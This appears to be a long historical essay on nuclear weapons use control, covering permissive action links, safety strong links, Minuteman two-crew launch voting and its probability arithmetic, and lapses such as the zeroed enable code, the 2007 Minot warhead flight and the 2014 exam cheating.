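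To prevent a bypass, designers first made the lock hard to reach. Early PALs were little more than attachments to a weapon's circuits, but later designers buried them deep inside the weapon. Some locks also carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. The manuals were also a weakness, because the laboratories gave the services detailed circuit information for maintenance and bomb disposal. In a 1961 safety paper, Stevens examined how much design detail the manuals for two weapons contained and how many copies would be distributed.

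Starting in 1961, the Livermore laboratory in California took a different approach. Its designers assumed that any lock could be destroyed, so they tried to make any interference with the lock ruin the weapon. Marvin Gustavson, who worked on this, wanted the idea included in a joint statement by the three weapons laboratories. Stevens, who was coordinating the document for Sandia, tried to soften the wording. Gustavson told him that he had already toned it down as far as he would accept, and that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if the wording were softened further. Sandia gave way, and the statement recommended research on "more tamper-resistant" weapons. After NSAM 160, the Atomic Energy Commission gave Sandia the main responsibility for such work, and Sandia adapted Livermore's concept.

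By 1964 tests had shown that the approach could work, and designers later built it into the more advanced PALs. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass one of these locks disables the weapon until a weapons plant rebuilds it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer as saying that bypassing a PAL should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

Specialists have disagreed about how far to trust PALs. Peter Feaver and Peter Stein wrote in 1987 that experts believed even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. Admiral Gerald Miller had been more cautious in 1976, telling a congressional subcommittee that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation. They may not have had the same locks in mind, since many weapons in 1976 had only the older kinds. Official language stayed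 cautious. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Defense Department safety manual, describes coded controls as a way to "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. It lists them separately from systems that detect tampering and disable the warhead, and from those that let troops disable it on command.

### From three digits to twelve

The categories below come from several public descriptions, which differ on small points such as whether the first electromechanical locks used four-digit or five-digit codes.

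| Type | Code | Typical weapons | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later four or five | Artillery shells, demolition charges, short-range missiles | Block a part or circuit that the weapon needs; some allowed split knowledge |
| Category A | Four digits | Pershing missiles | Electromechanical switch; a crew plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
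| Category B | Four digits | Bombs | Entry from the cockpit; crews could check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limited guesses |
| Category C | Six digits | Unclear; most accounts omit it | Disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | Six digits, several codes | Lance missiles, later bombs and artillery shells | Different codes for unlocking, training and disabling; protection against tampering |
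| Category F | Twelve digits | Newer weapons | Similar to D, with a longer code and at least partly electronic |

The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls these coded switches "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons. (The date looks too early, because the text mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.) "Supplements" seems right, since a PAL added a requirement to the rules about who could hold, move and fire a weapon.

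Category D's additional codes probably changed the system more than its extra digits did. Each weapon could have six unlock codes, any of which would allow arming, so weapons of different types in different places could share a code. A headquarters could unlock a chosen group with one short message and leave the others locked. This made it easier to decide who should hold the codes, because commanders no longer had to choose between a single code for all weapons, which would be disastrous to lose, and a separate code for each, which would be hard to send out in a war. Crews could also practice with a training code that produced a useful response without unlocking anything.

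### Protection against accidents

A PAL is a security device, meant to defeat a person who wants to set the weapon off. Such a person can learn from failure and look for weak points. Engineers do not rely on a PAL to keep a weapon safe in a crash or a fire. Separate safety devices guard against lightning, broken wires and clumsy handling.

Sandia has kept use control and safety apart since PALs began, in separate hardware and separate design groups. Stevens explains that the PAL and the safety switch, both normally open switches in the arming circuits, should close at different times. The PAL should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. The safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew is irrevocably committed to the target. A single switch for both jobs would have to close too late for readiness or too early for safety. The Pentagon's 1996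 manual describes use control and safety as "inseparable", but in the sense that officials must check any new control for its effect on safety.

An accident in January 1961, weeks after the inspectors returned from Europe, showed why safety needed its own hardware. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Another Sandia engineer, reviewing the accident in 1969, noted that short circuits and human error had moved that type of switch to its armed position on other flights.

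Around then Sandia's safety engineers began testing what happened to weapon parts in fires and crashes. Circuit boards melted and connected things that should have stayed apart, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. The engineers collected the wreckage in a "burned board room" to show to managers and officials.

The design that followed, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, surrounds the parts that can set off the weapon with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The barrier has openings for the arming signals, and each opening has a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that stays in its safe position if an accident damages it.

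A strong link unlocks only when it receives a "unique signal", a 24-bit pattern, and it locks up after one wrong bit. The signal shows that a person meant to arm the weapon, so it only has to be a pattern that a fire or a broken cable is unlikely to produce. Unlike a PAL code, it is not secret, and a thief who knew it would still have to get past the PAL.

No barrier survives every fire, so the design also includes weak links, which are parts the weapon needs to detonate. Engineers design them to fail early, for example by melting well below the temperature at which the strong links and the barrier would fail, so the weapon no longer works by the time the fire has broken down its protection.

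### Two links, each good to one in a thousand

The Pentagon's one-in-a-million limit for accidents dates from 1968. Nobody can test a switch in a million plane crashes. Sidney Drell, a physicist who chaired a congressional panel on the safety of nuclear weapons, explained how designers reach the figure anyway. Analysis and tests give confidence that a single strong link will fail less than once in a thousand accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

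1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

With a third independent layer it would be one in a billion.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the chance that both links fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If a crash violent enough to defeat the first link has a one-in-ten chance of defeating the second, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the standard allows.

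Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the risk that both links fail. Suppose each link fails one time in 1,000, and one in every hundred of those failures comes from a cause that defeats both links at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Shared causes alone would then defeat both links one time in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100), and improving the rest of the design can't bring the figure below that. To reduce the risk from shared causes to one in a million, at most one failure in a thousand could come from them. Anyone who relied on several AI systems to check one another would have to do the same calculation, and show how rarely the systems fail together as well as how rarely each one fails.

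One of Drell's two strong links responds to the signal from the person arming the weapon, and the other responds to the motion of a real flight, so an accident that imitates one trigger is unlikely to imitate the other. Weaver warns, however, that true independence becomes harder to achieve as a weapon grows more complex.

In 1962, after four bombs came off alert duty at an overseas base, crews found the safety switches of all four in the armed position. Sandia's investigator spent seven months tracing the cause. A loose nut inside a junction box in the aircraft had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line. The four switches were separate, but they all received current through the same aircraft wiring, so one fault affected all four.

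Operators can also disable a safety feature on purpose. The B61-5 bomb had the new safety hardware, but some of the aircraft meant to carry it for NATO were old F-4 fighters that could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that ground crews should send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be about as late as possible. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the strong link, the safety device that required the signal, when the bomb was loaded. Bombs on aircraft on peacetime alert therefore had only one of their two safety features working. If that feature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, so did the bomb's protection as a whole, whereas the standard was one in a million.

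Weaver reports that as late as 1990 only half of the weapons in the stockpile had the enhanced safety design. Officials thought it too expensive to rebuild old weapons, so the improvement came mostly from replacing them with new designs.

### Twenty years of interim locks

Locks against unauthorized use also spread slowly, despite Washington's backing. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program the government's top priority. Wiesner estimated that the full NATO program would be complete in August 1964. But in July 1964 the Department of Defense (1964) sent Bundy a schedule for a "modified installation" that also listed requirements for 1965 and 1966.

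The work was still unfinished ten years later. In 1974 an armed quarrel broke out between two NATO allies, and the secretary of defense learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs and that some of the allies' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. The two countries were presumably Greece and Turkey, since Turkey invaded Cyprus that summer. Bellovin's 2004 lecture gives a different version, in which the army and air force of one of these countries apparently confronted each other over the weapons. In both versions, allied forces were interested in unlocked American weapons, which was the danger the program was meant to remove. It took until 1976 for every weapon in the program to have a lock.

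In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, and some of these locks were still in use in 1987. Wiesner had proposed them as an interim measure until better equipment was ready. NSAM 160 had therefore met its stated goal of a lock on every weapon in NATO, but had not achieved Wiesner's hardest aim for about half of them.

Forces outside NATO adopted controls on their own schedules. American missile crews at home relied on an enable code instead of a PAL, and for years the Air Force set it to all zeros. The US Navy largely went without PALs at sea, on the grounds that few outsiders could reach its weapons and that it was hard to send messages to submarines.

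### Locks and two chains of command in NATO

Today the United States keeps B61 bombs in several European countries, some of which train their own pilots to drop them. This arrangement, called nuclear sharing, succeeded the aircraft arrangement that the inspectors saw in 1960. American troops guard the bombs in peacetime, and the bombs have PALs.

The Pentagon's 1996 manual describes how an allied crew would get a bomb in war. NATO's commanders send the allied flying unit authority for its mission. American commanders separately authorize the American unit guarding the weapon to hand it over and release it. The guards give the bomb to the allied unit only after valid orders have arrived by both routes. They remain responsible for it until they receive the order authorizing its release, which normally comes at the same time.

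The two governments therefore share the decision, much as Britain and America did with Thor, but a code has replaced the American officer's key. Troops can't get the code by overpowering one officer unless he knows it. The ally has no key, but it can veto a strike by refusing to send its aircraft and pilots.

The American side depends on small units at allied bases. Kristensen's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (2005) reports that in the early 1990s too many of these units' officers and enlisted people had little experience. Staff who handled the coded orders in the command posts arrived untrained, and most of the commanders were newly appointed and had never held a command at that level. In 1994 the Air Force introduced new procedures and added resources. A PAL would have stopped a pilot from arming a stolen bomb in those years, but it would not have helped an untrained officer recognize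 a false order.

In July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Analysts believed that the United States was storing several dozen B61 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey. Turkish authorities cut off the base's outside electricity and arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of aiding the coup. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs, but some analysts urged the United States to remove them.

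Ramey had worried in 1960 that a coup might put an American officer's key into the wrong hands. At Incirlik the locks greatly reduced that danger, because plotters who broke into the vaults would still have needed a code. But they could have held the bombs hostage, or tried to defeat the locks for as long as they held the base. If a PAL's purpose is to delay, its value depends on how soon American forces could retake the weapons, fly them out or disable them, and on whether the host country's forces would help or obstruct them.

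## How Minuteman crews vote to launch

The Air Force worried that a Minuteman crew might launch without an order, or fail to launch when the order came. It addressed both risks by having several crews vote. It did not have to worry about an ally seizing the missiles, because American officers look after them on American soil.

### From the order to the key turn

When the president orders a launch, the Pentagon's command center turns the order into an emergency action message, which is about 150 characters long, according to Knight-Boyle. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons. The command center can send it within a minute of the president's order.

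The crew first checks the message against a sealed authenticator, a card of codes much like the one the president uses to prove his identity. Both officers must authenticate the order before they enable or launch any missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996). One officer at a time may sleep on duty, but both must be awake while the authenticator's container is unlocked or the blast door is open.

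The crew also needs a launch key. Cannon (2018) recalls in *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* that, around 1968, the key lay in a small container that opened only with both the commander's and the deputy's combinations, so neither officer could take it out alone. The Strategic Air Command gave orders over a loudspeaker, and the crew's panel had no button for answering. Cannon writes that no response was necessary and the crew just did what they were told.

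The officers then enter the number of the strike plan, which switches the missiles from their peacetime aim at the open ocean to the plan's targets. They unlock the missiles with the enable code from the message, and at the set time they turn their switches together. The missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can call them back.

The controls have changed. At Delta One, each officer had a key, and the switches were 12 feet apart. Cannon describes one key for the commander and a separate cooperative switch for the deputy. According to Wiese, today's crews turn a key and three cooperative switches at once, which presumably requires both officers to use both hands.

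The switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both, but he could still threaten the other officer. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), by scientists and engineers who reviewed Minuteman before the first missiles went on alert, recommended a simple wall between the officers to prevent coercion. The Air Force doesn't seem to have built the wall, since Cannon writes that the crew's area had no partitions.

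### Why a crew must enable the missiles first

The first Minuteman design had no separate enabling step. *Doomsday Delayed* (Rubel 2008) tells how civilian defense officials learned of these early launch arrangements. Its publisher describes them as inviting an unauthorized or accidental launch of tens or even hundreds of missiles. The Fletcher committee had the same fear. At the time, a launch command went to all 50 missiles in a squadron, and the committee suggested that such a weapon needed more than the usual two people.

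The committee considered posting officers in a hardened room beside every silo, where they could keep the power to the missile's igniter cut off until a genuine order came. This would have required round-the-clock staff at 600 silos and doubled the missile's operating cost over five years. The committee settled for ten enable switches in each launch center, one for each of the center's missiles.

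These switches controlled a steady tone that the center sent to each silo to keep its missile safe. When the crew threw a switch, the tone stopped and the missile became ready to accept a launch command. A broken cable also stopped the tone and so enabled the missile. The designers chose this deliberately, favoring "always" in the always/never dilemma even though the switches were meant for "never". Otherwise, one explosion that cut the cables around a center would have disabled ten missiles.

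The U.S. Air Force committee admitted that its compromise had a weakness, because the enable switches were in the same room as the launch switches and the same two officers could reach both. It proposed to deny them access to the enable switches until they had set four dials to a four-letter code word that higher command could withhold. This would have helped only as long as the crew did not know the code word.

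### Five crews, fifty missiles

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centers, each with a crew of two. Each center is responsible for ten missiles but can send a launch vote to any missile in the squadron. According to a 2016 photo caption in Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, one key turn sends a vote to any number of these missiles.

The two votes that launch a missile have to come from different centers. In the 1961 design, equipment at each silo read the address of the center that sent a launch command and blocked further launch commands from that address, so a crew could not vote twice by turning its keys again. Each silo also relayed the command to its neighbors through buried cables, so a vote could reach the whole squadron even if an attack had cut many of the links.

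However, the silo equipment counted messages but could not verify that a crew had sent them. The committee found that one person on a maintenance visit could open a silo's decoders, learn the launch codes and, given enough time, generate two launch commands and fire the whole squadron's missiles. It asked for several guards on every visit and for decoders that erased their codes when opened.

The committee's engineers also worried about stray electricity. One safeguard was a mechanical wheel that advanced a step for each correct digit of an 18-digit binary code and returned to the start at the first wrong one. The engineers estimated that a random electrical signal would probably produce the right code in about 15 hours. The committee wanted the wheel to wait at least a minute after each wrong code. With 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible codes, random tries at one a minute would take about six months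 on average to find the right one.

### How a crew blocks a launch

A crew that sees an unexplained launch command can send an inhibit command to stop it. The 1996 rules require a crew without an authenticated order to start the inhibit procedure as soon as its equipment shows an enable or launch command. On the consoles Cannon describes, the plastic cover over the launch controls normally stayed open so the officers could reach the inhibit switch at once. At least two centers must normally be able to monitor and inhibit every missile in the squadron.

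John Bower, a RAND analyst whose study the committee excerpted, explained that the inhibit command protected against a crew that launched through error, confusion or disloyalty. But an enemy agent in one launch center could have used it to keep 50 missiles on the ground. The designers therefore made the inhibit command block only a single launch command. A second one, from a different center, started the countdown anyway. According to Wiese, the system still works this way today.

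In the 1961 design, if one crew sent an unauthorized launch command and a second crew inhibited it, the missiles stayed primed until someone had visited every silo to reset the equipment. Until then, one more launch command from another center would fire them. Some crews might not have known that the missiles were primed. The committee expected the officers to be "quite trigger happy" by then, and warned, "A psychotic can now act effectively." It recommended an automatic reset after a short delay and an indicator in each center. It also insisted that no single officer should be able to block a launch permanently.

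### What a single vote could do

The rule that two crews must vote has had an exception. In the original design, a single launch command could fire the squadron after a six-hour delay, so that one crew could still launch if an attack destroyed the other four centers. The delay gave any other surviving crew time to inhibit a launch it knew to be unauthorized.

The exception still existed in 1996, when U.S. Air Force rules set a "one-vote timer" that had to be long enough for the other centers to recognize a single launch command and inhibit it. The minimum was 30 minutes for one version of Minuteman and for Peacekeeper, another missile then in service, and six hours for a second version of Minuteman. "One crew can't launch by themselves," the code controller told Wiese. He may have left out this exception, or the Air Force may have removed it since 1996. Under the 1996 rules, his statement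 would have been true only if another crew was watching and inhibited the command in time.

Bower and engineers at Boeing had suggested another way to let a lone surviving crew launch. A single launch vote would expire after about five minutes, so one crew could never launch while the others were alive. A crew that believed it was alone would first send a coded request to the whole squadron, and its own vote would be enough only if no other center replied. This would have removed the six-hour wait. But a saboteur who cut a center off from the others might have given its crew the power to launch alone. The committee rated the scheme highly for flexibility, but found it would take too long to build and add only a little safety.

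In peacetime the Air Force has guarded against the opposite danger, a lone center with no other crew to stop it. Under the 1996 rules, if equipment failures left only one center able to monitor and inhibit the missiles, that center normally had to give up its ability to launch. Its control panel kept only the inhibit code, and the panels that could launch stayed at the missile base under two-person control. If the Air Force returned a launch-capable panel to the center during a high alert, two crews had to serve there together, and both had to authenticate an order before launching. This restored the check of a second crew, though four officers in one room can influence one another more easily than crews miles apart.

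### The vote from the air

The second vote can also come from an airborne command post, though ground crews normally keep the missiles from receiving its commands. The 1996 rules forbid crews to let an airborne "hold-off timer" run down to zero without authorization. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes a description in which crews send the missiles a stand-down order every six hours. If a crew doesn't respond to the prompt within ten minutes, the missiles become able to receive a launch command from an aircraft. Nothing launches when the timer runs out, because people in the aircraft still have to send the command.

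The aircraft and silos are linked by radio, so the link can fail. A 2020 instruction from Strategic Command, which now runs the American nuclear forces, grades the link as fully satisfactory at 99% connectivity and unacceptable below 96% (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*).

### The arithmetic of two votes out of five

The squadron vote is an example of a k-of-n rule, under which an action needs the agreement of at least k out of n parties. For Minuteman, k is two and n is five. If each party votes yes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least k votes is

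P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parties out of n. With two votes out of five, it is easier to subtract the two outcomes that fall short, no votes and exactly one vote:

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

Suppose first that there is no order, and that each crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to launch anyway during some period. The chance that both crews in a given pair try is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. A squadron's five crews make ten possible pairs, so two or more crews would try about once in 10 million such periods. In 1961 the Air Force planned 600 missiles, enough for twelve squadrons, and the risk of this happening somewhere in that force would be about 1 in 830,000 per period.

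Now suppose a valid order arrives and each crew refuses it with probability 0.2, so p is 0.8. All five crews refuse with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Exactly one crew votes to launch with probability 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0064. These add up to 0.0067, so the launch goes ahead 99.3% of the time.

The table applies the same assumptions to every possible threshold.

| Votes needed out of five | Chance of a launch by rogue crews | Chance that a valid order succeeds |
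| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 99.3% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 billion | 94.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 trillion | 73.7% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million trillion | 32.8% |

Requiring two votes instead of one makes a rogue launch 5,000 times less likely and lowers reliability by less than one percentage point. The two-vote rule guards against rogue crews without letting a few refusers block an order. Requiring a third vote would lower reliability by another five points, and requiring unanimity would let any one crew stop the launch.

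Knight-Boyle points out that a launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four officers could be enough to stop the ground crews from launching if each served in a different crew. A crew can't vote to launch if either officer refuses, so a crew refuses more often than either of its members. If the two decide independently, a crew refusal rate of 20% means that each officer refuses about 10.6% of the time.

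The advantage of having five crews shrinks as an attack destroys launch centers. At the same refusal rate, a valid order succeeds 97% of the time with four crews left, 90% with three and 64% with two. With one crew left, it could succeed only if the timer ran out or an aircraft took over.

The one-vote timer adds some risk of a rogue launch. One of the five crews would go rogue about once in 2,000 periods. If each of the other four independently failed to inhibit the launch one time in ten, all four would fail once in 10,000. A lone rogue crew would then launch once in 20 million periods, which adds 50% to the risk from two rogue crews. The flaw that the Fletcher committee found was much worse. Once a launch command and an inhibit command had left the missiles primed, one more rogue crew among the other four could fire them. The chance of that was about 1 in 2,500.

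The refusal rate of 0.2 is only an illustration, and outsiders can't check it. Hayes reports that the services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon, but the results are secret. Those estimates also combine refusals with lost messages and mistakes. The tests use exercise messages, so they can show how quickly and accurately a crew works but not whether it would turn the keys in a real war.

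The formula also assumes that the crews decide independently, which the U.S. Air Force committee thought inappropriate for people who work in similar surroundings. The committee had no systematic data, but noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers "occur in spurts".

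## Workarounds and lapses, 1962–2014

The enable code protects against a rogue Minuteman crew only if the crew doesn't already have it. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson's *Q&A* (2018), and later became a prominent researcher on nuclear command. He maintained that every crew had the code when he served, which the Air Force flatly denied.

### The code 00000000

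*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) recounts a conversation in January 2004 between Blair and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on the Minuteman missiles. McNamara said he had personally seen to the locks and considered them essential to preventing an unauthorized launch. Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command had installed them and then set them all to zeros, so that every crew knew the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara replied, and asked who had authorized it.

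According to Blair, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might delay a wartime order. As part of the launch checklist, his crew had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed any digit other than zero.

The story reached a wide audience in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, reports that the reply described enabling and launching as separate processes that depend on codes kept outside the launch centers. Blair called the reply misleading at best and disingenuous at worst.

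In response, Blair (2015) quotes an Air Force technical manual for the Minuteman missile, as revised in June 1973. It describes a panel with eight thumbwheels that "under normal conditions" stood at 00000000. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on this panel by 45 degrees. The panel then passed a "secure code" to a second panel, which sent the enable command. The crew's checklist included turning the switch but not entering a code. The March 1978 manual added a step requiring the crew to insert an unlock code first. Blair found no earlier mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

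The Strategic Air Command's declassified official history for 1977 also supports him. It describes a program that would end each launch center's ability to launch independently by "removing the launch enable code" from the center. The command's historians wrote this in 1978, long before the dispute over the zeros, so they had no reason to slant it.

Together these documents are strong evidence that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything from outside. They leave some doubt about whether 00000000 was "the code". The 1973 wording could also mean that the zeros were only the dial setting and that the panel already held the code that went to the missile. In that case the Air Force's sentence could be literally true, but it would still have misled Congress, because a crew that can release a code by turning a switch doesn't need to know it. The codes kept outside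 the launch centers also date from after 1977. Blair wrote in *MAD Fiction* (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, that before 1977 crews needed no unlock codes to launch, which avoids the question of what the zeros were.

Other parts of the story have less support. The documents Blair quotes do not record the decision to use zeros or the reasons for it, so his account is the only support given for the command's motive. The starting date of 1962, which news reports repeated, is also doubtful. In August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on fitting the missile with permissive action links (PALs) until a feasibility report was ready, so crews probably had no such panel to set to zero during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

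The computer scientist Bellovin raised a different objection in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), writing that Blair had confused a PAL with a control on the missile. This is correct, but it doesn't rebut the claim that crews could enable their missiles on their own. It helps explain why the command might have felt free to leave the lock open. Bellovin thought the government did not build PALs with its own launch officers in mind. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons for NATO and not missiles in Montana, so Blair accused the Air Force only of violating the order's spirit. Bellovin wasn't particularly surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared a lock that failed in wartime.

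The PALs on alert bombers' bombs were also unlocked in advance, but the crews still needed a code for a cockpit switch that, by Blair's account, controlled the bomb bay. The Minuteman crews of the early 1970s had no second code, so their main remaining safeguard was the launch vote, which required a second crew.

### Sleeping crews and Rivet Save

In the 1970s, the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer Minuteman crews. Each crew would then spend more time on alert, so the command proposed letting one officer sleep during a shift. This conflicted with the two-person rule, which required both officers to be awake to watch each other.

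According to Blair, the officers had been sleeping on duty all along, and the Air Force had tolerated it. The passage he quotes from the official history doesn't go that far, but it states that the Rivet Save program was meant to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept". The command first removed the enable code from the launch centers, then installed a panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew entered a code sent with the launch order.

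The command formally gave up a rule in exchange for a working lock, but if Blair was right about the sleeping, crews were already ignoring that rule. Because the code was held at a distant headquarters, the lock could also stop two officers who had agreed to act together, which the rule could not do.

Blair had asked for the locks for a different reason, the risk that terrorists might seize control of a launch center. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he warned it of this risk by letter and later through Congress. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published "The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs", whose first recommendation was to activate the locks that McNamara believed were already working. The command activated them the same year. Bellovin took this as a swift official reaction and concluded that Blair, not the Pentagon, had been right about the risk.

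The article was probably not the main cause. The command had 1,000 missiles, ten to a launch center, so it had about 100 centers to refit and must have planned and ordered the equipment well before 1977. Blair's earlier letters may have had some effect. But the passage from the official history mentions only the sleeping crew member, so the lock that McNamara thought essential to central control seems to have come into use largely because the Air Force wanted to save on staff.

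Schlosser wrote that the new equipment removed the timer that could let a single vote eventually launch a squadron. Blair corrected him in 2014, writing that crews could no longer set the timer but that it still existed. Since 1977, however, a lone crew would also have needed the enable code.

Crews also had to improvise when the official safeguards were not enough. The 1962 Minuteman checklist describes an alarm meaning that a missile had met about half the conditions for launch and one more error or malfunction could start the countdown. The crew could recalibrate the missile, which would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, a security team would park its truck in neutral on the silo lid, hoping that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid open. He says teams did this several times during the Cold War, for reasons that included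 false indications of a launch.

### Six warheads fly to Louisiana

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. Nobody on board or at either base knew they were there. The plane was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles with their warheads removed, six on a pylon under each wing.

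The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, explains the mistake. Staff at Minot had decided to send a different pylon from the one scheduled, because its missiles had parts closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan, but the change never reached the documents crews used for their daily work. The crews therefore collected the original pylon, which nobody had prepared and which still had its warheads installed.

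Four groups at Minot were supposed to check what was in the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew that towed the pylons, the crew chief at the aircraft and the flight crew. None of them followed the procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer from the flight crew inspected only one of the two pylons, the one without warheads. The loaded plane then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before the local convoy crew followed its checklist and found the warheads.

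The checks had been weakening for years, through changes that each made the work a little easier:

- The storage crew needed about 45 minutes to check every weapon, and nothing else was supposed to happen until it finished. To save time, the convoy crew had begun hitching up the trailer during the check.
- Crews had once marked pylons of inert missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones. By 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper, placed somewhere on the pylon.
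- The Air Force had once required a signature and a check of serial numbers each time a weapon changed hands. It had dropped this for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles.
- The checklists told crews to "verify" the payload. Some crews did not think that this meant looking at it.

Inspectors had missed all of this. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the board's study, told senators in February 2008 that the scope of nuclear inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. An inspection might require a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

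The four groups at Minot were separate, but the same paperwork led them all to believe that the missiles were inert, so this was a common-cause failure. A second person in each group would not have helped much if that person had read the same documents. The two-person rule requires each partner to recognize a wrong act, and here the wrong act looked routine. The error was caught at Barksdale because people looked inside the missiles, though they probably had no more reason to be suspicious than the checkers at Minot.

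Investigators disagreed about how far the problem went. The general who led the Air Force's own review called the flight an isolated incident, although his review found that studies over the previous 15 years had raised many of the same points. The Defense Science Board wrote that the problems had developed over more than a decade and that the Department of Defense had done little about credible warnings. In June 2008 the secretary of the Air Force and its chief of staff resigned over this and other incidents, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. That October the Air Force announced a new command for all its nuclear bombers and missiles.

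The board wanted bomber units to rehearse their nuclear mission more often and more fully. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists argued in *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* that crews who practice more also handle more weapons, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. He proposed removing nuclear weapons from bomber bases instead. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the country still needed nuclear bombers. If it did, the board had a reasonable case for more practice, since its later discussions with other crews pointed to "significant confusion" over the rules for moving missiles.

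### Dull Swords, cheating and screening

The military has code words for mishaps with nuclear weapons. A "Broken Arrow" is an accident, a "Bent Spear" is a significant incident short of an accident, and a "Dull Sword" is anything less serious. Kristensen asked the command responsible for the bombers for its list of Bent Spears and Dull Swords. The list included 237 Dull Swords since 2001 but no Bent Spears, so the Minot flight was missing. An officer told him off the record that nobody had known how to classify the flight.

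Blair later cited a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 Dull Swords from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. They ranged from broken equipment to security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional. The total doesn't measure close calls, because a Dull Sword can involve a vehicle that could carry a nuclear weapon but had none on board, according to The Black Vault. It also doesn't show that the problems were getting worse. Kristensen's list came from one command, and until 2005 the Air Force deleted Dull Sword records once it had fixed the problem, or after two years. Staff may also have reported more after Minot. Blair doesn't say how many violations were intentional, which would better show whether crews followed the rules.

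In 2014 the Air Force found that missile officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams. *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that investigators discovered the cheating while investigating cocaine and ecstasy use among launch officers. They first identified 34 cheaters, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92 officers. The two-person rule requires a second qualified person, and the Air Force used these exams to help decide who was qualified.

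Less than a year earlier, an advisory group led by Welch had called the nuclear Air Force "thoroughly professional, disciplined". According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit* (2014), an officer at Minot wrote that same month that his missile unit was suffering from "rot". Even an experienced critic like Welch, who had exposed the thin inspections of 2007, could miss problems that officers inside the force knew about.

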